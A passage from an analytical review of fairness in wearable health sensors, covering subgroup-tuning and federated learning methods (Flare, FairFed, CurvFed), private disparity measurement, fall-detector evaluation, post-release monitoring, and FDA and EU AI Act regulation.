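All these methods are vulnerable to wrong labels. Suppose a stress detector is right 90% of the time, and 10% of the questionnaire labels are wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector will disagree with the label on 18% of recordings, and the label will be wrong in half of those. Giving all the recordings in that 18% more weight would train the next model partly on questionnaire errors.

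### How Flare works

Roy and colleagues designed Flare, a method for wearable and health data that uses both the loss and a measure of how stable the model's predictions are.

The loss of a neural network depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One can picture it as a landscape in which training moves downhill into a valley. Near the bottom, moving the parameters a small distance δ in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about

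½ × λ × δ²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. In a narrow valley, where λ is large, a slight change in the parameters can alter predictions. Roy and colleagues cite research on pruning which found that groups with higher curvature tend to lie closer to the model's decision boundary and get less accurate predictions.

Calculating λ exactly requires a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, which has 2.5 billion entries for a network with 50,000 parameters. Flare approximates it with Fisher information:

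F = average of g × gᵀ

Here g is the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss for one example changes with each parameter. The largest eigenvalue of F (its value in the most sensitive direction) stands in for λ. For a single example, this eigenvalue is the squared length of g, which in logistic regression equals (1 − p)² × |x|², where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer and |x| is the size of the input. An input the model gets right with 60% confidence therefore scores 16 times as high as one of the same size that it gets right with 90% confidence. So in simple models, much of what Fisher information adds is a measure of closeness to the decision boundary.

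Flare begins by training one network on 80% of the training participants. The network learns to reconstruct the signal and to predict the label, and training minimizes

(1 − α) × reconstruction error + α × [β × prediction loss + (1 − β) × Fisher penalty]

The penalty applies only to examples the network already gets right, because stabilizing a wrong answer would make it harder to correct.

The software then describes each recording by its internal representation in the network, its loss and its Fisher value, and sorts the recordings into clusters called latent subgroups. Because it sorts recordings rather than people, one person's Monday and Tuesday recordings can end up in different clusters.

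Each cluster then gets its own copy of the network, with the early layers fixed and the later ones tuned on the remaining 20% of training participants. The loss for this stage includes a do-no-harm term:

max(new loss − old loss, 0)

The term adds 0.1 if a recording's loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and nothing if the loss falls to 0.3. The software also periodically averages all the copies, tests the average on each cluster, and keeps it only where it improves the F1 score. The rule discourages harm to clusters, while the similar requirement that Tan and colleagues used for medical images protects known groups.

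Using Flare on a watch raises a problem because the loss and the Fisher value both depend on the correct label. Roy and colleagues state that Flare learns the clusters once and reuses them on the device, which leaves open how it would assign a new, unlabeled recording to a cluster.

The same problem could inflate the test results. If the team used true labels to sort the test recordings into clusters, a recording's cluster would carry information about its label. Suppose the shared network is nearly always wrong in one cluster of a yes-or-no task. A copy tuned to reverse the network's answers for that cluster would be nearly always right, but only for recordings that someone had already labeled, since the sorting requires the label.

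### Benefit, harm and equity

Roy and colleagues score a method by comparing each group's F1 with its F1 under an ordinary model:

benefit = average F1 across groups − average F1 under the ordinary model

harm avoidance = the smallest change in any group's F1

equity = standard deviation of F1 across groups under the ordinary model − standard deviation under the new one

In the diabetes data, for example, F1 rose from 68.4% to 71.3% for women and from 61.2% to 74.2% for men. The benefit score is 7.9 points, harm avoidance is 2.9 and equity is 3.0. Equity improved because the gap shrank from 7.2 points to 2.9, although men now have the higher F1 instead of women. Calculating the scores requires demographic records, but the team used these only for testing.

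The table shows the F1 for the average person and the three scores, averaged over attributes such as sex, age and type of device.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | F1 per person, ordinary model | F1 per person, Flare | Benefit | Harm avoidance | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 11 | high blood glucose | 61.8% | 73.3% | 12.5 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| EDA (skin conductance and other signals) | 76 | stress | 86.9% | 88.9% | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
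| Intern Health Study | 85 | good or bad mood | 57.4% | 62.6% | 4.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

All nine scores are positive. Flare had a higher F1 than four other methods that don't use demographics, though adversarial reweighting scored within about a point of it for the interns. Flare's results also varied less from person to person in the diabetes and stress data.

The diabetes result is weaker than it looks. People aged 20 to 40 and users of one insulin pump have identical F1 scores under every method, so they are presumably the same participants. The scores for study cohort and wristband brand also mostly match. The average over five attributes therefore counts some of the same improvements twice. In addition, the team used the test participants to choose which version of the first network to keep, which tends to inflate results.

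The size of the clusters' contribution is also unclear. On the diabetes data, the first network alone, trained without the Fisher penalty, already had a benefit of 8.0 and an equity score of 9.1. Adding the penalty reduced these to 0.7 and −1.3, and only the complete method did better than the unpenalized network.

For the interns, the average harm avoidance score is 1.3 in the main comparison but 6.0 in a later table. The F1 scores for individual groups support the lower figure. The F1 for Black interns stayed at 50.9%, while the F1 for White interns rose from 61.0% to 64.4%. The equity score for ethnicity was positive even though the gap between the two groups grew from 10 to 13.5 points. Adversarial reweighting raised the F1 for Black interns to 57.9%.

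### Do clusters of errors match groups that matter?

Flare can narrow gaps between groups only to the extent that its clusters overlap with those groups. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which attributes underlie the clusters. Their evidence of overlap is indirect because it comes from changes in the scores of known groups, and the result for Black interns suggests that the clusters can fail to overlap with a group.

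Suppose a fifth of men's recordings and a fifth of women's fall into a cluster where a model is wrong half the time. On the remaining recordings, it is wrong 2% of the time for men and 8% for women. The overall error rates are 11.6% and 16.4%. Halving the errors in the difficult cluster would lower both rates by 5 points, so the gap would stay at 4.8 points. The gap comes from the other cluster, which looks unproblematic because errors there are rare.

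Searching for people with high loss misses disadvantaged people whose errors are not unusual. For example, if someone leaves their phone in a locker at work, their recorded and predicted step counts are both too low in the same way, so the loss is not unusually high.

High-error clusters may reveal people whom demographic comparisons overlook, and helping them is worthwhile whether or not they share a sex or race. But a cluster may also contain only noisy recordings, in which case tuning a model to it would not help anyone.

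A team could test how well the clusters match demographic groups by asking a few hundred volunteers for demographic information and comparing how often each group's recordings fall into each cluster. It should also repeat the training with random clusters of the same sizes. If the gaps between groups shrink just as much, the improvement comes from the extra tuning, not from finding hidden groups.

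### Training without collecting the data

Flare avoids demographic labels during training but still needs everyone's recordings in one place. Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the recordings. A server sends the current model to the participating devices or organizations, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the updated parameters, which the server averages before starting another round. Google has used this method to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, and Apple has used it to help Siri recognize a speaker.

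The standard procedure, federated averaging, weights clients by their amount of data:

new parameters = sum of (client's examples / all examples) × client's parameters

Weighting people by how much data they contribute favors those who wear their devices more. If nine people wear a watch for 16 hours a day and a tenth wears it for four, the tenth person gets 2.7% of the weight instead of the 10% that equal weighting would give.

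A watch usually holds data from only one person, so it can't compare men with women or balance their data in training. A clinic may have data from both sexes but only one age group. Even if a model works equally well for every client, it may not work equally well for every demographic group. For example, it could be 80% accurate in every household but 90% accurate for men and 70% for women.

Cheap devices may drop out of training altogether. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, explain that servers may choose clients by availability or computing resources, so those with weak hardware or unreliable connections risk being left out repeatedly. Suppose 30% of users have a cheap phone that meets the server's deadline in one round out of ten, while everyone else's phone always does. The cheap phones will supply only 4% of the updates, so the finished model will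 have learned little about their sensors or their owners.

One remedy is to guarantee each client a minimum number of rounds, although waiting for slow phones lengthens training. Defenses against malicious clients can also exclude people. Taik and colleagues cite research in which such defenses misclassified under-represented clients as attackers.

### Reweighting the clients

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, have each client reduce bias in its own data and then adjust how much each client counts. In every round, a client calculates how far the fairness gap in its own data is from the gap in everyone's data. The server needs only totals for this, and a cryptographic method called secure aggregation hides each client's contribution to them. The weights change as follows:

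new weight = old weight − β × (client's difference − average difference)

Suppose three clients have equal weights and gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points, the overall gap is 20 points, and β is 1. The clients' gaps differ from the overall gap by 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The weight of the client with the 20-point gap rises to 0.40, and the other two weights fall to 0.30. The idea is that reducing bias at a client whose gap is close to the overall gap is most likely to reduce the overall gap.

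The team tested this on data from nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital, using wearable signals to predict whether a person's stress on a given day was above their own average. The three clients were day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants. The parity gap is the difference between the sexes in the share of days flagged as stressful, and the opportunity gap is the difference between them in true positive rates.

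| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.567 | −0.166 | −0.199 |
| Reweighting within each client | 0.567 | −0.041 | −0.064 |
| FairFed with the same reweighting | 0.556 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

FairFed almost eliminated both gaps, but ordinary reweighting within each client removed three-quarters of the parity gap without reducing accuracy. The model was also weak. About 47% of the days were stressful, so always predicting "not stressed" would be right about 53% of the time and have no gap.

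Local reweighting isn't always enough. Ezzeldin and colleagues predicted income from census data, with each US state as a client. Local reweighting slightly widened the opportunity gap, from 6.2 to 6.6 points, while FairFed reduced it to 5.0.

FairFed may work poorly when each client is one person's watch. If a client has data from only one sex, FairFed can't calculate a gap between the sexes, so it uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy to set the client's weight. If the model is 80% accurate overall but 50% accurate for one wearer, that wearer's weight will probably fall, so the people for whom the model is least accurate would have less influence on it.

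Astral, a 2024 system by Yasmine Djebrouni and colleagues, makes the fairness requirement a limit:

choose client weights to maximize accuracy, subject to bias ≤ a chosen threshold

An evolutionary algorithm searches for suitable weights by repeatedly varying candidates and selecting among them. The developer must decide before training how much bias to accept, which makes the trade-off explicit. Sharma and colleagues object that both Astral and FairFed require clients to use sensitive attributes to calculate fairness.

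### CurvFed

Sharma and colleagues' own method, CurvFed, applies the curvature idea behind Flare to federated learning. Each client minimizes

α × prediction loss + (1 − α) × λ / number of correct predictions

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information for the examples it gets right. It sends λ and its loss to the server with the updated model, which adds only eight bytes. The server gives more weight to clients with low loss and low curvature, and it also averages models from different rounds, which tends to find flatter valleys.

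The reason for reducing λ is that a client loses accuracy when it replaces its own best model with the shared one. If the two models are a distance δ apart, the extra loss is at most about

(length of the gradient) × δ + ½ × λ × δ²

so a small λ limits the damage.

This protection is weaker for small groups. If a group provides 5% of a client's data, the curvature of its loss can be up to 20 times the client's overall λ, because the overall figure is an average in which 95% of the data comes from other groups. Sharma and colleagues get a tighter bound by assuming that the loss curves most in roughly the same direction for every group.

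Giving more weight to clients with low loss also seems to favor people the model already serves well. The formula limits this effect because it applies a softmax (a function that turns numbers into positive shares adding up to 1) twice, so no client can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. With many similar clients, the weights are almost equal.

The table compares federated averaging (before the arrow) with CurvFed (after it). The gap is the difference in true positive rates between the sexes, in percentage points.

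| Data | People | F1, several people per client | Gap | F1, one person per client | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi gestures | 12 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 41 → 35 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 44 → 38 |
| Wristband stress | 48 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 32 → 26 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 38 → 24 |
| Body-worn motion sensors | 18 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 48 → 41 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 45 → 42 |
| Children's speech | 76 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 16 → 11 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 11 → 5 |

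CurvFed narrowed the gap in all eight comparisons, but most of the gaps remain large. When each client was one person, as with a personal watch, F1 fell in all four datasets. The team divided each client's data between training and testing, so the results don't show how well the method works for new users.

The best argument for the method is that it can reduce several gaps without information about what causes them. In the WiFi data, the gap between receiver orientations fell from 51 to 40 points. In the stress data, the gap between wristbands on the left and right hands fell from 46 to 43, although two other methods reduced it further, with a lower F1.

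CurvFed's development still relied partly on demographic data. Sharma and colleagues chose α partly by a score that adds the relative gain in accuracy to the relative reduction in the gap between the sexes. A developer with no record of sex couldn't calculate this score. Some of the improvement comes from existing techniques for finding flat valleys. In the speech data, these techniques alone reduced the gap from 16 to 13 points, and the complete method reduced it to 11.

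The team also ran the training on two phones, two desktop computers and two small computer boards. The extra calculations took a fraction of a second per client, but training time tripled on one of the boards, from 0.25 to 0.77 seconds. The delay is harmless for such small models, but with larger ones, a method meant to improve fairness could cause weak devices to miss more deadlines.

### Measuring a gap privately

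Juarez and Korolova propose a way to measure disparities without learning anyone's group for certain. They use local differential privacy, in which each device adds randomness to its data before sending anything. For any report y and any two people's data v and v′,

P(report y | data v) ≤ e^ε × P(report y | data v′)

A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, makes it harder to infer a person's data from the report.

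With two groups, the device reports the owner's true group with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% when ε is 1, and otherwise reports the other group. It also measures how well the model works on its own data. This score needs protection too, because if a model works worse for women, a low score suggests that the owner is a woman. If the device has switched the group, it replaces the score with zero. In either case, it then adds noise to the score. The server adds up the scores reported for each group and rescales the total to correct for the average effect of the randomness.

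A single report reveals little, but the noise averages out over many devices. With 10 million devices, an ε of 1.86 is enough to keep the error in the measured gap below one percentage point with 99% probability. With 100,000 devices, the same ε only keeps the error below 10 percentage points. These limits are conservative, and the actual errors in the team's simulation were about a tenth as large.

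That simulation used movement data from 87 recorded sessions, in which a simple model detected lying down 89% of the time for men and 72% for women. The researchers randomly copied these results to represent 10 million devices. The simulation is a fair test of the noise but not of the sensor, because they had removed some of the movement data to make the task harder.

Error is a serious problem for small groups, and it grows rapidly for those with less than 1% of the devices. With a million devices and an ε of 1, Juarez and Korolova's formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for a group that includes half of them. For a group with 1% of them, the standard error is about 15 points, even though the group has 10,000 members. It is this large because most of the reports carrying the group's label come from devices outside the group that switched their label, and their noise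 obscures the members' real scores.

Repeated measurement also weakens privacy. If a company measures the fairness gap after each of ten updates, with a privacy budget (ε) of 1 each time, the total can reach 10, which gives almost no protection.

For small groups, a panel of volunteers who openly share their demographics is more practical. Suppose 400 men and 400 women each contribute one fall, and a watch detects 80% of the falls in each group. The standard error of the gap in detection rates would be about 2.8 percentage points, similar to that of a private measurement on 44,000 devices. A team could also recruit 400 people from a group that makes up only 1% of its users. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they give up privacy that other users keep.

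### Whom does federated fairness serve?

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that many don't specify who needs protection or from what harm. A "client" might be a phone owner or a hospital. Equal accuracy across hospitals helps the hospitals, but it doesn't show that their patients get equally good care.

Some definitions of fairness protect the system more than the people in it. "Collaborative fairness", for example, gives clients rewards or better models in proportion to what they contribute. This makes sense for competing companies that want to keep out free riders, but in wearables it could give a worse model to someone with a cheap watch and few hours of data, who may need a better one.

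The experiments often don't reflect the harms that motivate them. Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field they addressed. Most split standard datasets, such as images of handwritten digits or the Adult income data, among simulated clients. A rare digit then represents a disadvantaged group, and the experiment leaves out the poor connections and local circumstances that affect real people.

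FairFed and CurvFed do better on this point because both used real sensor data. But the FairFed study grouped nurses into clients by job. Closing the gap between men and women also doesn't determine who should see the predictions. Taik and colleagues recommend asking who could be harmed at every stage, from choosing the task to releasing the model. Here, that would mean asking the nurses whether they want anyone to predict their stress.

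## How can a system be kept fair after release, and who is responsible?

A gap in performance between groups can open after release even if the model stays the same. Suppose a watch needs a pulse signal of at least 1, on some scale, to report a heart rate. When new, it gets 3 from a light-skinned wearer and 1.2 from a dark-skinned one. If its lights dim by a fifth over the years, the signals drop to 2.4 and 0.96, so only the dark-skinned wearer stops getting readings. Yfantidou and colleagues warn that sensor drift, which heat and humidity can also cause, may affect some regions or groups more than others.

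Users and conditions change too. Cold weather narrows the blood vessels in the skin and weakens the pulse signal, so a test result from July may not hold in January. Runners may be the main buyers of a new model at first, and retired people may buy it two years later when the price drops. An update that saves power by lowering the sampling rate could widen a gap between groups, as lower rates often did in Hutiri and colleagues' speech models.

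### Staged falls and real ones

With fall detectors, the mismatch between training data and users can exist from the first day. The people who most need a detector are older and fall by accident. Developers can't ask frail people to fall, so they mostly train detectors on falls that healthy young volunteers act out, usually onto a mat. Volunteers staged the falls in two common datasets, MobiFall and MobiAct, although Radanliev (2025), in *Privacy, ethics, transparency, and accountability in AI systems for wearable devices*, describes both as coming from real-world scenarios.

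Many detectors look for a moment of near-weightlessness followed by a sharp impact. The speed at impact is

speed = √(2 × downward acceleration × height)

A volunteer staging a fall whose hips drop freely by 90 cm lands at 4.2 m/s. An older person who slides off a chair while gripping the armrest might drop 45 cm at half the acceleration and land at 2.1 m/s. A detector tuned to the harder impact could miss that fall. Mats have the opposite effect because they soften staged impacts, so developers need recordings of real falls to know how much staged and real impacts differ.

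Such recordings are scarce. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls by patients at high risk. On average the algorithms detected 57% of the falls, far fewer than in earlier tests on staged falls, and the best detected 83%. They raised between 3 and 85 false alarms in a day of monitoring three typical patients. Newer algorithms may do better. The study included no accidental falls by young people, so it cannot show how much of the drop comes from age and how much from the difference between staged and real falls.

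### Monitoring without labels

Once a detector is on sale, its maker knows when it raised an alarm, but not when someone fell and no alarm went off. Changes in the input are the easiest thing to track because they require no labels. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed:

divergence = sum of new share × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 60% of a group's windows show little movement, 30% moderate movement and 10% vigorous movement. A year later the shares are 70%, 25% and 5%, which gives a divergence of 0.028. If this group makes up a tenth of users and nobody else changes, the divergence across all users is only 0.00025, about a hundredth as large. A company that monitors only the total would probably overlook the group's change.

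Input monitoring also flags harmless changes, such as people walking less in winter, and misses some harmful ones. For example, if a new medicine makes some wearers faint and sink slowly to the floor, only their falls will look different, not the rest of their day.

Comparing alarm rates between groups can reveal a large, sudden increase in false alarms among wheelchair users, for example, but it is poor at revealing missed falls. Suppose 2,000 older wearers together have 100 falls a month and each set off one false alarm a month on average. If an update lowers the detection rate from 80% to 70%, the monthly total drops from 2,080 alarms to 2,070, while chance alone typically moves it by about 45. A steady difference between groups is also ambiguous, because one group may fall more often.

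A small labeled sample can show what share of falls a watch detects, provided the team samples people rather than windows of sensor data. A watch that checks every ten seconds for 16 hours a day makes about 2.1 million checks a year. If the wearer falls 0.6 times a year, there is one fall in every 3.5 million checks, so a few thousand randomly chosen windows would almost certainly contain none. Calling 300 older wearers every month would turn up about 180 falls in a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. The margin would be wider if a few people had most of the falls. Some people also forget their falls or hide them from relatives. Calling only the people whose alarms went off is cheaper, but it shows only how many alarms were false.

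Yfantidou and colleagues note that ground truth for falls depends on users reporting them, and reporting can differ between groups. Someone with dementia who lives alone, for example, may never report a fall. If a detector misses 100 falls in each of two groups, and 40 of the misses in one group lead to complaints but only 10 in the other, the company may fix the problem for the group that complains more.

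The same review suggests unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to new users using their unlabeled data. This could help a detector adapt to a slower walk. It could also fail if the software treats a frequent faller's stumbles as normal movement, so some labeled falls are still necessary.

### When an update changes more than it should

Correcting a bias in a watch's heart rate estimate can cause new errors, because the watch uses that estimate to calculate other measures. Yfantidou and colleagues point out that changing the heart rate model can alter the calculated resting heart rate, even when the change benefits a minority group.

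Suppose a watch has read 4 bpm too high for some wearers at rest, and an update removes the error. A wearer whose resting rate appeared as 64 bpm now gets the correct 60. If their maximum is 190 bpm, a walk at 100 bpm goes from 29% to 31% of their heart-rate reserve. An exercise app with a 30% cut-off now gives them credit for the same walk, which is an improvement.

Illness alerts could get worse, though. Suppose the software alerts people when their resting heart rate is 5 bpm above their usual rate. An infection raises this wearer's true rate by 7 bpm, to 67, but the software still has 64 stored as their usual rate, so it calculates a rise of only 3 bpm and sends no alert. Wearers whose readings were always accurate still get alerts.

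Yfantidou and colleagues recommend that developers disclose each new version and publish performance and fairness reports with it. For such a report, a team could run the old and new versions on the same raw recordings and compare every output that depends on heart rate, group by group. This would reveal the problem with the illness warning, and the team could recalculate people's usual levels before releasing the update. But the comparison requires the raw light signal, so it can't be done with data from a watch that stores only the calculated heart rate.

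### Two sets of design advice

Two frameworks cover the whole life of a sensing system. Zhang and colleagues proposed six steps in 2023, and Yfantidou and colleagues make fourteen recommendations, which they call "fairness by design". The numbers in the table refer to these fourteen recommendations.

| Stage | Six-step framework | Fourteen recommendations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Identify and prioritize those affected | Consider body type and health as well as legally protected attributes (1) | One trial on two existing datasets, without interviews |
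| Data | Collect inclusive data | Recruit and label more diversely, record attributes, check outliers, sensor error and windowing (2–7) | Experiments on some choices, such as sampling rate and wear-time rules |
| Model | Choose or design fairness-aware algorithms | Try mitigation methods, allow for cheap devices, generate artificial data (8, 9, 11) | Small trials with mixed results |
| Evaluation | Justify the measures and discuss possible harm | Use several measures and combined groups (10) | Many tests, but no agreed limit |
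| Openness | Report results to those affected and protect their privacy | Publish a report with each version (14) | Advice |
| After release | Monitor and improve | Watch for drift and reassess, even without labels (12, 13) | Advice |

Zhang and colleagues start with people and bring the results back to them, so their approach is more likely than the fourteen recommendations to reveal that a fall detector misses falls by people with walking frames. The recommendations are more specific about devices, and following them is more likely to catch a bad update.

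Neither framework has had a full test. Zhang and colleagues list case studies and interviews with affected people as future work. The later trial in *Illuminating the Unseen* covered the choice of groups and the evaluation, but not the release or monitoring of a system. A stronger test would compare products from teams that followed a framework with products from teams that didn't.

The frameworks also leave open who must act when monitoring finds a gap. A company could name in advance the person responsible and the limit that triggers action. For example, it could withdraw any update that lowers fall detection among older wearers by more than 5 points.

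### Oximeters and the FDA

Regulators can require some of this for medical devices, but they have moved slowly even on the well-documented errors that oximeters make on dark skin. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* describes a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have run a test without mentioning it in the summary, but a hospital choosing a device can't see the result.

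The FDA proposed more detailed advice in its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to the agency's announcement, studies should include more people and measure skin tone with both a color chart and the angle that Martin and colleagues used. A manufacturer that shows comparable accuracy across skin tones could say so prominently on the label. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency also recommended retesting devices it had already cleared, and that it plans to list online the devices labeled as performing comparably.

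The draft is still not in effect. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeter guidance only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the draft is now a second-tier priority for the year starting in October 2026. Even the final version will be a recommendation, and the response to the 2013 advice suggests that some manufacturers will not follow it.

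Guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life is further along. It moved from the second tier in the 2026 plan to the top tier for 2027.

### When a reading counts as wellness

A manufacturer can avoid medical-device review by selling a low-risk product only for general wellness. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version in January, the agency "does not intend to examine" whether such products are medical devices or comply with the rules for them (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA continues to ease regulatory hurdles for wearable health products*).

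Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA's general wellness policy now expressly covers noninvasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose. These devices must not pose a safety risk or substitute for an authorized medical device. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a product's messages may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the appropriate range, but they should not name a disease or present the reading as a diagnosis.

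The boundary has moved quickly. In July 2025 the FDA warned the company WHOOP that it was selling a blood pressure feature without clearance. The National Law Review reports that the FDA objected to the feature's daily estimates and to the phrase "medical grade". Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the FDA's new policy as a step back from that position.

Whether a product is exempt from review depends largely on what the seller says it is for, but buyers may use it for something else. Healthcare Dive notes that the draft oximeter guidance excludes wellness oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online. Someone with pneumonia could use one to decide whether to go to the hospital, and a reading that is too high on dark skin would be just as dangerous as the same error from a medical device. There is still a reasonable case for exempting simple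 products, since reviewing every sleep score would be expensive and might keep cheap devices off the market.

Yfantidou and colleagues go too far in calling high-stakes uses such as detecting atrial fibrillation "largely unregulated", since Apple needed FDA clearance for its irregular-rhythm alerts. However, other functions on the same watch may not have been reviewed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how people use a system. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Wellness products can fall outside this category because EU law does not treat software for lifestyle and well-being as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must check the system's data for bias and keep collecting performance data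 after release. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

The Act has stricter rules for emotion recognition. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a pulse or a voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems count as high-risk. Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a sensor that detects tired drivers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the exception. An employer in Europe could therefore have trouble using a stress model like the one Ezzeldin and colleagues trained on nurses' data.

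The high-risk duties have not yet begun. The *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emotion recognition and managing workers, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, medical device manufacturers must still monitor their products under the EU's existing device law.

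### From a missed pulse to a lost discount

Some employers give staff wearables and reward those who stay active. The rewards and penalties can include cash, gift cards and changes to insurance premiums. Angelucci, Li and colleagues (2022) describe how such programs can work in *The paradox of the artificial intelligence system development process*, but they do not document a case of anyone losing a benefit because of a sensor error.

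Suppose an employer lowers premiums for people who are active for at least 150 minutes a week. Two groups of employees both average 170 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30, so about 75% of each group should qualify. Employees' watches count a minute as active if the heart rate is high enough, but they fail to detect the pulse in 10% of the second group's active minutes. That group's recorded average is therefore 153 minutes, and only 54% qualify. The disparate impact ratio is 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold.

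US rules from 2013 offer only partial protection. If a health plan rewards an activity such as walking, it must offer an alternative to people whose medical condition makes the activity unreasonably difficult or inadvisable. This requirement doesn't cover an employee who did the exercise but whose watch lost their pulse because of dark skin, since they have no such condition.

Several people could have prevented the loss. Angelucci and colleagues distinguish the service designer, who plans the program; the algorithm designer, who invents the model; the system deployer, who chooses the device and adapts the model to it; and the end-users, who here are the employees. They argue that the people least involved during a system's life have the most influence over it. The service designer sets the terms at the start, and the employees who live with the results have almost no say. The scores behind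 this argument are the researchers' own judgments, but they fit the example. The deployer could have tested for missing readings, and the service designer could have decided not to count a missing minute as inactivity.

The manufacturer also shares responsibility, since it knows the sensor best and may not publish full specifications. Under the EU AI Act, the employer would be a deployer with its own duties. If the program's scores affected the terms of someone's employment, the system could count as high-risk, and from December 2027 the employer would then have to monitor it and tell workers about it.

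The term "false positive" can cause confusion in these programs. Angelucci and colleagues first use it for an unhealthy employee whom the model labels healthy, and later for a healthy employee whom it labels unhealthy. When a "healthy" label earns an employee money, labeling a healthy employee unhealthy denies them that money, while labeling an unhealthy employee healthy may delay a diagnosis. A program needs to report both errors for each group.

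Checking for these errors creates a privacy problem, because data from a wearable might reveal a pregnancy or an expensive illness. Angelucci and colleagues cite a proposal to give employers only anonymous totals. An outside administrator could calculate the rewards and compare groups by attributes that employees choose to provide. The administrator could also let anyone dispute a result with other evidence, such as a week of readings from a chest strap, without asking about their skin tone.
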